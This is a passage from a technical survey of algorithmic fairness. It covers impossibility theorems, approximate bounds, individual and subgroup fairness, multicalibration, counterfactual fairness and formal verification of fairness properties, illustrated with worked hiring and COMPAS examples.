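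The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow, and each criterion as a direction in which to measure it. The groups satisfy a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to that direction, because the arrow then has no length in that direction. Similarly, measuring an upright stick only from north to south and from east to west gives a length of zero. If the data can take infinitely many values, the arrows lie in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so for any finite list of directions there is an arrow at right angles to all of them. Groups that differ by such an arrow satisfy every criterion on the list but fail the criterion that measures along the arrow itself.

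For example, suppose everyone in group a has five years' experience, while half of group b has two years and half has eight. Both groups have the same average experience, so comparing averages reveals no difference. But a rule that requires at least six years selects nobody from group a and half of group b. One could add that rule to the list, but the groups might still differ in some other respect.

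The mathematics is sound, but it answers the question in the heading only if "fair" means that the groups' data are identical, which is a strange requirement. Two groups of applicants may fail the criterion only because they differ in their hobbies or their distance from the office, even if the model ignores these differences. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. Identical data would not guarantee fairness either. Two groups might have the same distribution of exam results although one had much worse schools, and many people would hesitate to call equal treatment of those results fair.

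Satisfying a criterion establishes only the equality it states. A regulator who cares about equal selection rates can still check them, but cannot infer from them that no other rule or rate would reveal a difference. A finite list of criteria is sometimes enough. If features take only finitely many values, a finite list can show that two distributions are the same. If someone cares only about criteria that are linear in a set of features, equal averages for those features guarantee that all such criteria hold. A small number of the most informative criteria can also capture much of the difference between two distributions. Using one standard measure of distance between distributions, Matsui Smola and Smola found that the best 2 criteria accounted for all but about 10% of the squared difference between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Reaching the same level on two income datasets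 took 12 and 30 criteria.

An engineer might try to remove group differences from the data before training by converting each person's record into new features that look the same in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola show that this approach faces the conflict in the first row of the table of conflicts. When base rates differ, features that have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same true outcome, carry no information about the outcome.

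### Limits from hard cases, scarce data and simple models

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, asks whether equality on a single measure, rather than on several criteria at once, is compatible with good performance. The measure is the ratio of a model's average loss in one group to its average loss for everyone else. The loss can be any non-negative quantity, such as the share of mistakes.

Requiring equal error rates may make a model worse without helping anyone when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the best possible model makes mistakes about 20% of the people in group b, who are a fifth of the applicants, and about 5% of everyone else. No model can do better than 20% in group b, so equal error rates mean at least 20% for everybody. The model would then make at least four times as many mistakes about the other applicants as it needs to, and nobody in group b would be better off.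 This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a useful warning about rules that consider only the ratio between groups' error rates.

Than shows that the same inequality applies when the kind of model sets the floor on the error rate. A simple formula may be unable to represent the pattern in group b, so no amount of data will bring its error rate there below 20%. The firm can overcome this limit more easily than the one above, by choosing a more flexible model or collecting better features.

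Than's third result is weaker than its description. It covers tasks where a perfect and perfectly fair model exists but has to be learned from a finite sample. For any learning method, there is some such task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4, and Than concludes that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable. But the bound allows a ratio of 1, which means that the two costs are equal, so it doesn't rule out perfect parity. It is quite plausible that models learn less about small groups because they see fewer examples, but this inequality doesn't prove it.

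### Settling for approximate equality

Requiring the criteria to hold only approximately does not remove the conflict in general. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score approximately meets their three conditions, then either the base rates are approximately equal or the prediction is approximately perfect. The important question is how close these approximations must be, and Matsui Smola and Smola give bounds that one can calculate with.

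For a calibrated score whose class averages differ between groups by at most some tolerance, the average distance between score and outcome can be no more than

tolerance ÷ difference in base rates.

With base rates of 50% and 20% and a tolerance of 0.05, scores may be off by at most 0.17 on average. That is demanding. In group a, a calibrated score that gives 0.8 to everyone the model shortlists and 0.2 to everyone else is off by 0.32. With the COMPAS base rates, only 12 points apart, the limit is 0.41, when simply giving everybody their group's base rate would be off by about 0.5. (Meeting the limit is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the class averages are close.)

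A similar bound applies to demographic parity and equalized odds. In either group, TPR − FPR is at most the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the difference in base rates. If the shortlisting firm allows each gap to be five percentage points, and the base rates differ by 0.30, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.10/0.30, or a third. Its present model reaches 0.60 in group a and 0.75 in group b, so the firm would have to give up a lot of accuracy to stay within both limits.

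For COMPAS the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.83, which is no obstacle because COMPAS scores less than 0.3. If a tool this weak had equal error rates, its selection rates would differ by only 3 or 4 points, whereas the actual difference in higher-risk labels was 24 points. Inaccurate tools can more easily reconcile demographic parity with equalized odds, but that is not a reason to prefer them. Precision would still differ by 11 points, 59% against 70%, if both groups had the error rates of white defendants. The seriousness of the conflict therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are, how well the model predicts and which two criteria are involved.

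### Calibrated scores, equalized decisions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions made from them. According to a summary in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar (2021) take this approach and give the exact conditions under which suitable scores exist.

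The shortlist shows that this can work. In each group of 1,000, let the scores be as follows.

| | Score | People | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| | 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Group b | 0.50 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| | 0.06 | 680 | 40 | 640 |

The scores are calibrated within both groups, up to rounding. If the firm shortlists everyone above 0.4, its decisions have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so they satisfy equalized odds. One threshold works for both groups here, but in other cases the firm would need a separate one for each.

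This contradicts neither theorem. Qualified applicants have an average score of 0.68 in group a and 0.41 in group b, so the scores fail balance for the positive class. The decisions' precision also differs, at 80% in group a and 50% in group b. Someone who sees the scores knows how strong each candidate is. But if the firm shares only the shortlist, a manager who learns these rates has a reason to trust candidates from group b less.

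The firm's original model was better at recognising unqualified people in group b, and equalising the error rates means discarding some of that ability. The firm could do so by lottery, keeping each of the 200 people on group b's original shortlist with probability 96% and adding each of the 800 it had rejected with probability 16%. On average, the new shortlist would contain 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people. Hardt and colleagues had already proposed using such randomised decisions to equalise error rates.

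### Keeping calibration and one kind of balance

Geoff Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that scores can stay calibrated while one kind of error is equalized between groups. Doing so, however, means withholding information about randomly chosen people in the group that the model serves better.

In the original shortlisting model, suppose the calibrated scores are 0.8 for shortlisted applicants and 0.2 for rejected ones in group a, and 0.8 and 0.05 in group b. Qualified applicants then average 0.68 in group a and 0.65 in group b. The firm can remove this difference by ignoring what it knows about a random one in six applicants in group a and giving each of them the group's base rate of 0.5 as a score. The scores remain calibrated, and qualified applicants now average 0.65 in both groups.

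This helps nobody in group b. By chance, a strong applicant in group a may drop from 0.8 to 0.5, while a weak one may rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The other balance condition still fails by a wide margin, because unqualified applicants average 0.35 in group a and about 0.09 in group b. Deliberately ignoring evidence about a random sixth of the people looks wasteful in hiring and would be very hard to defend in a court or a hospital.

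### When people respond to the rule

The theorems assume that base rates are fixed. This assumption is wrong for some kinds of behaviour, because people change what they do once they know how an institution will judge them. In Penn and Patty's model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax, and the institution can decide how much depends on its verdict.

In the model, a favourable decision is worth an amount r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of that decision from FPR to TPR, so it pays to comply if its cost is no more than

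r × (TPR − FPR).

The base rate of a group is then the share of its members whose costs fall below this value, and the institution can shift it by changing r. Penn and Patty first equalize the error rates by randomising some decisions. They then set the stakes for each group so that the same share of both groups complies, which equalizes the base rates. Precision is then equal too, by Chouldechova's identity. Equal base rates were already one of the exceptions to the theorems, and Penn and Patty add a way to produce them.

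In Penn and Patty's first example, the costs of complying follow bell curves of the same width but are higher for group Y than for group X. Without incentives, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. The institution can raise Y's rate to 50% only by attaching larger fines or rewards to its decisions about Y than to its decisions about X, so two people who receive the same decision would face different stakes because of their group. Penn and Patty prove that such unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher across the whole range.

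If the cost curves cross, the same stakes can produce equal base rates in both groups, but the compliance rate depends on where the curves cross. In the second example, strong incentives raise compliance to 84% in both groups, and the same decision has the same consequences for everyone. In the third, equal stakes produce equal base rates only if the institution penalises compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both groups. All the statistical criteria then hold, even though the system discourages the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

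To use the method, an institution would need to know how costs are distributed in each group, and people would need to know the rule before they act. Penn and Patty say their model suits continuing choices such as tax compliance. It does not suit a medical diagnosis or a past criminal record, which incentives cannot change.

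## Fairness for individuals, subgroups and causes

The criteria so far compare averages over large groups. A firm can satisfy them and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently, or shut out a small part of a group that does well on average. The averages also don't show whether sex or race affected the result. Researchers have written stricter definitions for each problem, but these need inputs that the group criteria don't: a measure of how similar people are, a list of subgroups, or a causal model.

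### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in the paper that also formalised statistical parity. Their definition starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which runs from 0 for people the firm should treat alike to 1 for people it may treat completely differently. The decision rule gives each person x a probability p(x) of a favourable decision. For yes-or-no decisions, Dwork and colleagues require

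|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that the outputs may differ no more than the people do.

Suppose two applicants have the same test results, but one has six years' experience and the other has five and a half, and someone has set the distance between them at 0.1. If the first has an 80% chance of being shortlisted, the second's chance must be between 70% and 90%. A model that gives the second applicant a 55% chance breaks the condition, regardless of either applicant's sex.

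A rule without randomness gives everyone a probability of 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. If the pool contains a chain of applicants from the weakest to the strongest, each less than 1 from the next, the rule must accept or reject them all. To meet the fairness condition and still accept some applicants and reject others, the firm needs a lottery for people in the middle. Dwork and colleagues look for the rule that serves the firm best among those that meet the condition. For a finite list of people and a known distance, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

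Firms often check the condition on scores instead, which is much weaker. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are close, but a threshold of 0.5 turns them into a no and a yes. To show how little compliance can mean, Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, moved all the scores of a model trained on the COMPAS data towards 0.5, to a tenth of their original distance. The rate at which similar defendants' scores differed by more than the permitted gap fell from 22% to zero, but every decision at the 0.5 threshold stayed the same.

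### Where the distance comes from

Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They admitted that justifying it was one of the hardest parts of their framework. They proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity between two groups only if the groups are close under the distance, which roughly means that one could pair their members so that partners are similar on average. If the distance puts typical men and typical women far apart, a firm may shortlist men and women at very different rates and still be individually fair.

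Several researchers have tried to learn the distance from human judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can hardly quantify how similar two people are, but can more easily name pairs who are equally deserving. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, approximates the distance by questioning a human arbiter, assuming that the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit bias. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that Ilvento's method needs some numerical answers as well as error-free comparisons.

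Olson and colleagues ask experts only questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?" and allow for errors in the answers. In their model, an expert is more likely to answer correctly when the two distances differ more. For example, if the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert picks the nearer person 73% of the time. They prove that their estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people and the number of computing steps grow. The proof assumes that a single true distance exists, that it has a particular form based on weighted differences between features, and that experts' mistakes are random. If the experts share a prejudice, the estimated distance will reflect it.

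People also disagree about who is similar. Shah had ten annotators judge 500 pairs of black defendants from the COMPAS data, and ten judge 500 pairs of white defendants, with race left off the profiles. Their agreement was 0.55 for the black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah then asked thirty black and thirty white respondents how far apart the scores of similar defendants could acceptably be. A typical black respondent accepted a gap of about 4 points half the time, and a typical white respondent a gap of about 6, but the study could not establish that the two populations differ.

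Meeting several communities' standards at once can require much larger changes to scores than meeting any one of them. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One community wants a gap of at most 1/6 between the first two people and between the last two, and another wants the same for the middle pair. The firm can meet either standard by moving scores by 1/12. To meet both, it must move some scores by 1/4, because the three limits together allow a gap of at most 1/2 between the first and last person. Shah proves that with n people, meeting all the standards at once can require moving scores up to n − 1 times as far as meeting the most demanding one alone.

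Someone must also decide which features count towards similarity. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) sets out an experiment to test whether race should be one of them. Participants see pairs of defendants whom a similarity function rates as alike but who received different risk predictions. If participants often call the difference fair, the function has probably matched the wrong people. The experiment compares how often this happens with and without race in the function. It measures public opinion about fairness, which may be the best available evidence but can be wrong.

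Once the distance is settled, a computer can check all 499,500 pairs in a fixed list of a thousand applicants in moments. Guaranteeing the condition for everybody who might apply is harder. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling can do this, since a pair outside the sample may always break the condition, and it proposes a weaker guarantee between individual and group fairness. For some neural networks, software can prove the condition for whole regions of inputs, but someone still has to supply the distance.

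### Every combination of attributes

Subgroup fairness also compares rates, but across many more groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why this matters. Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply, and the firm shortlists all the black men, all the white women and nobody else. The shortlisting rate is 50% for men, for women, for black applicants and for white applicants. Separate audits by sex and by race would both find parity, although the firm shortlists no black women.

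We cannot demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore begin with a stated list of groups, such as all those definable by combinations of protected attributes. For every group on the list, they require

(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

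where γ is a tolerance. Black women in the example score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting by size is necessary because a sample contains too few members of a tiny group to estimate its rate. But it means that small groups get the least protection. If 1% of applicants belong to a group that the firm never shortlists, and the overall rate is 50%, the product is only 0.005, which passes with a tolerance of 0.01.

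The list of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require each one to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the one that contains everybody. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), estimating 59,049 frequencies with 95% confidence in all of them together takes only about four times as many people as estimating one. A computer can also check this many groups one by one. But with forty attributes there are about 12 billion billion groups, and the auditor needs a more efficient way to search.

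Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is essentially as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning. The task there is to find a rule that predicts a set of labels better than a coin toss, given that some rule in a certain class does clearly better than one, without assuming anything about where the labels came from. Here, the labels are the firm's decisions, and the rule must predict them from protected attributes alone. In the example, guessing "rejected" for black women and "shortlisted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. When half of all applicants are successful, any sizeable group with an unusual selection rate provides a rule that beats a coin toss, and any such rule picks out a group with an unusual rate. A method that always solved one problem would therefore solve the other.

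Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the hardest cases of this problem in a reasonable time, even when the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used plain regression to search a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained models whose false positive rates were approximately equal across a very large class of groups. If an auditor finds a group that the firm treats unfairly, anyone with the data can confirm it by counting. If a search with these methods finds none, either no such group exists or the method missed it.

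### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends calibration in a similar way. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a tolerance, in every group on a list of possibly overlapping groups. The crude model that gave everyone in group b the score 0.2 is not multicalibrated if the list includes the subgroup of b with a degree and half of that subgroup is qualified.

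Their algorithm builds a multicalibrated score by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Choose a group from the list and a narrow band of scores, and collect the members of the group whose current scores are in that band. Skip the set if it is very small.
3. Compare the average score of these people with the share of them who are truly positive, estimated from a sample.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all of these people's scores by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
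5. Continue until no group and band needs correcting, then give everyone in a band that band's average score.

Suppose group b has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. Of the 250 applicants with a degree, 125 are qualified, as are 75 of the 750 without one. If the list contains group b and these two subgroups, the algorithm makes three corrections.

| Set corrected | People | Old score | New score | Fall in total squared error |
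|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of group b | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90 |
| group b with a degree | 250 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| group b without a degree | 750 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

Even if correcting one group upsets another that overlaps it, the algorithm can't go round in circles, because each correction reduces the total squared error, as the last column shows. This total is the sum, over everybody, of the squared difference between a person's score and their true probability of being positive. Shifting the scores of n people by an amount δ, so that their average score matches their true average, reduces the total by exactly n × δ². For 1,000 people who start at 0.5, the total is at most 250, and it can never go below zero. If the algorithm corrects only sets of at least 50 people, and only differences of at least 0.05, each correction removes at least 50 × 0.0025 = 0.125, so there can be no more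 than 2,000 corrections. Nobody has to know the true probabilities, which appear only in the proof. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the total still falls by a fixed minimum when the averages are estimates with a small enough error.

For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy little, if at all. Every correction moves the scores closer to the truth overall, so a firm can start from its existing model instead of from 0.5 and end up with scores that are about as accurate or better.

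The estimates take more care than in an ordinary audit because the sets that the algorithm examines depend on its earlier corrections. If it reuses one sample many times, it may fit accidents of that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting with techniques from differential privacy, a way of answering questions about data while revealing very little about any one record. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) has since settled how much data the task needs. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data if the number of groups grows as the error shrinks, and about four times as much, as in ordinary calibration, if the number of groups is fixed.

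*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm whose sample size has the best possible dependence on accuracy. The algorithm uses a standard learning routine to search the groups instead of checking them one by one. The paper also shows that estimating how far a given model is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated model. In such cases, an auditor might find it easier to train a multicalibrated model than to measure how far a vendor's model is from multicalibration.

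Multicalibration cannot correct unfair data, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. If managers' ratings understate how well members of group b do the job, the algorithm will move that group's scores towards the understated ratings. If the firm records only which group applicants belong to, the algorithm cannot identify subgroups within those groups.

### What would have happened otherwise

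Multicalibration, like the group criteria, uses only patterns in the data, not their causes. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) take causes into account by asking whether a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different.

To make this exact, they use a causal model. A graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and equations determine each variable from its causes and from background factors U, which nobody records. Write D(a) for the decision that a person would receive if A were set to a. A rule is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a, and for every other value a′,

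P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The earlier rule shortlists everyone with at least five years of unbroken employment. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let X be years of unbroken employment, and let U be the years that a person's drive and luck would give them if sex made no difference. Suppose that being a woman reduces X by two years, because families and employers expect women to take career breaks. The graph is A → X ← U, and the equation is X = U − 2A. Kusner and colleagues calculate a counterfactual in three steps, shown below for a woman with four years, whom the rule rejects.

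1. Abduction: work out the background from the facts. Since 4 = U − 2, U is 6.
2. Action: set A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Prediction: recalculate the rest. X is now 6, so the rule would shortlist her.

The rule is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though a one-line proof showed that changing only an applicant's sex never changes its decision. That proof held employment fixed, but in the causal model employment can change with sex. The firm could make the rule counterfactually fair by shortlisting everyone for whom X + 2A is at least 5, which is equivalent to U being at least 5, but it would have to use the applicant's sex to do so. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about an insurer that charges more for red cars, where people of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than others. With linear equations, adding race to the insurer's regression removes the unfairness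 caused by leaving it out.

They also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They believed that race and sex affected every available feature, so they had to infer background variables, such as a student's "knowledge", from test scores and earlier grades. The typical error rose from 0.87 with all features to between 0.92 and 0.93 with the fair models. They thought the first-year grades were biased too, so part of the increase may come from not reproducing that bias.

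### Two causal models, one dataset

Whether a rule meets a causal definition of fairness depends on the causal model, and we often can't determine from data which model is right. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply pass a timed test, and the firm shortlists everyone who passes. Let U be an unrecorded trait that half of each sex has. Here are two explanations of the results.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
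|---|---|---|
| Who passes | people with the trait | men with the trait and women without it |
| Share of men who pass | 50% | 50% |
| Share of women who pass | 50% | 50% |
| A woman who passed, had she been a man | would have passed | would have failed |
| Verdict on the firm's rule | counterfactually fair | unfair to every applicant |

The second model is contrived, but no amount of test results could rule it out. Even an impossible experiment that assigned people's sex at random would give 50% in both groups under either model. This is an example of the identification problem. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, so counterfactual assumptions are usually unfalsifiable. They recommend treating these assumptions as provisional conjectures.

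An auditor can still refute counterfactual fairness by finding unequal selection rates, provided that sex is independent of the background factors. Under this assumption, men's actual selection rate is also the rate that women would have had as men, so a counterfactually fair rule must select both at the same rate, which is demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are almost equivalent. Equal rates do not establish counterfactual fairness, however, since both models in the table have them.

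Data usually don't determine counterfactual probabilities, even when the true causal graph is known. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) makes this point and computes bounds for the probabilities instead. For the original shortlisting model, with selection rates of 50% and 20%, and again assuming that group membership is independent of the background, between 30% and 70% of group b would have received a different decision as members of group a. For the timed test, the range is an uninformative 0% to 100%.

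A modeller has to make further assumptions to get a single answer. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) favours models in which the imagined world stays as close as possible to the real one. In the timed test example, this modest-sounding assumption would decide the case, because it selects Model 1, which clears the firm.

### Which paths count, and whether race can be switched

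People who agree on the causal model can still disagree about whether a rule is fair. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men but tended to apply to more competitive courses. If applicants chose their courses freely, one might accept differences that arise through that choice and object only to a direct effect of sex on admission. Path-based counterfactual fairness allows for this by changing the protected attribute while keeping the variables on acceptable paths at their actual values. In the employment example, a firm that regards career breaks as free choices would hold the woman's four years fixed, and its rule would pass. A critic who holds employers responsible for the breaks would use the same equations but let the four years change, and the rule would fail.

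A more basic objection is that nobody can switch a person's race and keep everything else the same. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the definition implicitly assumes a person's other properties stay the same when the social category changes, and that someone has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and how close they are to ours. A black applicant who had been white might have had different parents, a different school and a different neighbourhood, so it is unclear who the comparison is about. The definition does let features such as schooling change, but it holds U fixed, and the modeller decides what belongs in U.

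Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Experimenters already make one such change when they randomise the names on job applications, which alters the race that an employer perceives. (Researchers do something similar to language models by swapping names in prompts.)

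This is a good answer for perceived race, because an experiment can test it. But the rule about unbroken employment would pass any test with randomised names, because changing the name doesn't change the work history. Showing that the rule is unfair requires an account of how sex or race affected people's lives before they applied, which experiments on the firm's model cannot provide.

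## Proving fairness when the model can be inspected

Suppose the shortlisting firm has settled on a definition of fairness and lets an inspector open its model. The inspector can then treat the definition like any other requirement on a program and try to prove that the model meets it. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, set out what such a proof needs:

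- the decision program, which may be a neural network;
- a population model, a small program that generates random applicants with features in realistic proportions;
- a specification, such as "women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's".

Verification software takes these inputs and tries to prove that the specification holds or that it fails. For some specifications, one counterexample is enough to show failure. The software may also run out of time and give no answer.

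Their running example is a hiring rule that considers only college rank and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed the college's rank minus five. In the population model, college rank and years of experience follow bell curves centered on 25 and 10, but members of a protected ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower. The rule never uses ethnicity, but under this model it hires about 19% of people outside the group and 9% of those inside, a ratio of 0.48.

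Albarghouthi and colleagues repaired the rule by multiplying experience by five, which raises the ratio above their threshold of 0.9. The repaired rule is also far less selective, hiring about 87% of people outside the group and 82% of those inside. It still counts as a repair because the specification doesn't limit how many people the firm hires.

### Adding up boxes

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) automated these proofs. In the hiring example, each applicant is a point in a three-dimensional space whose dimensions are ethnicity, college rank and experience. The applicants the rule hires from outside the group fill a region with flat sides, some of them slanted. The share of the population that falls in this region is the probability that a person is both outside the group and hired.

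Slanted shapes are hard to measure, but boxes are easy. If the population model draws each feature independently, the probability of a box is the probability of its range of ranks, times that of its range of experience, and so on. FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes:

1. Ask a solver for a box that lies wholly inside the region. (A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or shows that none exist.)
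2. Add the box's probability to a running total, which is a lower bound on the probability of the region.
3. Ask for another box that doesn't overlap the earlier ones.
4. Fill the space outside the region in the same way. One minus that total is an upper bound.
5. Stop when the bounds decide the specification.

Suppose the boxes so far show that the firm hires between 40% and 46% of women and between 50% and 52% of men. The ratio is then between 0.40/0.52 = 0.77 and 0.46/0.50 = 0.92, so it could be above or below 0.8. If further boxes narrow the ranges to 43–45% for women and 50.5–51.5% for men, the ratio is at least 0.43/0.515 = 0.83, which completes the proof. Another person can check the result without trusting the software by confirming that each box lies where it should and adding up the probabilities again.

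Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 13 programs trained on census income data, each with three population models, and required a ratio above 0.85. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems within 15 minutes each, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. The largest neural network had three inputs and two hidden neurons (the units between input and output), and FairSquare timed out on it with all three population models.

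### One program, two verdicts

A proof about selection rates holds only for the population it assumes. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, and women's approval rate must be at least four-fifths of men's.

| | Men above the cutoff | Women above the cutoff | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | pass |
| Second city | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | fail |

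Although the lender runs the same code in both cities, a correct proof of fairness for the first doesn't establish fairness in the second, so a certificate has to specify the population it covers. For a rule this simple, the lender could instead publish that it passes wherever the share of women above $40,000 is at least 0.8 times the share of men. A network with dozens of features rarely has such a short condition.

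The census experiments had the same problem. One population model assumed that all features were independent, while the other two allowed them to be related. A decision tree with four conditions, none of them about sex, passed with the independent model and failed with the other two. If sex is unrelated to every other feature, any rule that ignores sex must select men and women at equal rates. A vendor who chooses the population model can therefore get such a rule certified by assuming independence.

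Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a government agency could publish the population model, based for instance on census data, so that the vendor would not choose it. But a census describes residents, and the people who apply to a particular lender may be quite different.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

FairSquare struggles with small networks partly because computing the exact volume of a flat-sided shape is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. The hardness applies to exact answers in the worst case, but a verifier often needs only a good approximation.

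Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, made verification faster by accepting some chance of error, which the user sets beforehand. Their tool, VeriFair, samples people at random from the population model, runs the decision program on each, and updates its estimate of each group's selection rate. It stops when the estimates are accurate enough to decide whether the program meets the fairness specification.

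Knowing when to stop takes care. An ordinary margin of error is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and someone who checks after every draw and stops at the first clear result gets many chances to be wrong. VeriFair uses a wider margin that remains valid whenever it stops. After n draws from a group, the margin is

√( [0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)] / n ),

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that group's rate.

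Suppose we allow a total chance of error of one in ten billion, split equally between the sexes. If the sampled rates match the true ones, VeriFair needs about 155,000 simulated people of each sex in the first city and about 64,000 in the second. The second city needs fewer because its ratio of 0.75 is further from the threshold of 0.8 than the first city's 0.83. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, no sample would be large enough.

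In the largest test, one neural network classified sketches as dogs or not, and another served as the population model by generating sketches like those drawn by people in the United States or elsewhere. Together they had about 16 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The specification required the classifier to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as those drawn inside it. The true ratio was about 0.59, and VeriFair took about ten minutes to establish that the classifier failed, with the same one-in-ten-billion chance of error (the paper gives 606 seconds in its results and 697 in its introduction). With a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.85, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours.

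The one-in-ten-billion chance of error covers only bad luck in the draws. A mistake in the population model is probably a much larger risk. Bastani and colleagues point out that their tool could instead use real applicants as they arrive. An unfair system might then be in use for some time before the tool detected it.

### Searching for two people treated differently

Sampling works for claims about rates, but it can't prove that no possible applicant would get a different decision if only their sex changed. Many verifiers check this version of individual fairness. To do so, a verifier sets up two copies of the network and uses a solver to search for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but lead to different decisions.

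The solver may find a discriminatory pair, show that none exists, or run out of time. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that when Biswas and Rajan ran their tool, Fairify, on 25 classifiers in 2023, it found a discriminatory pair for 19, left 6 undecided, and verified none as fair.

A tiny network from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how the search works. Its inputs are a protected attribute x₁, between 0 and 8, and another feature x₂. It computes

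h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), score = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂,

and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. A person with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 scores 0.2 and gets in. One with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1 scores −0.6 and doesn't. If the specification treats people as similar when their x₂ differs by at most 1, these two are a counterexample.

Proving that no counterexample exists takes more work. Change the 1 in the score to a 2, and the network accepts everyone with x₂ between −1 and 1, since the lowest possible score is 0.4. Many verifiers calculate a range for each neuron instead of trying every input. Here h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14, which gives a lower bound on the score of 2 − 2.8 = −0.8. The verifier can't yet rule out a rejection, because it ignores the fact that no input makes both neurons 14 at once. Splitting the range of x₂ tightens the bound:

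| Range of x₂ | Largest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 14 | 14 | −0.8 |
| 0 to 1 | 14 | 8 | −0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 14 | 5 | 0.1 |

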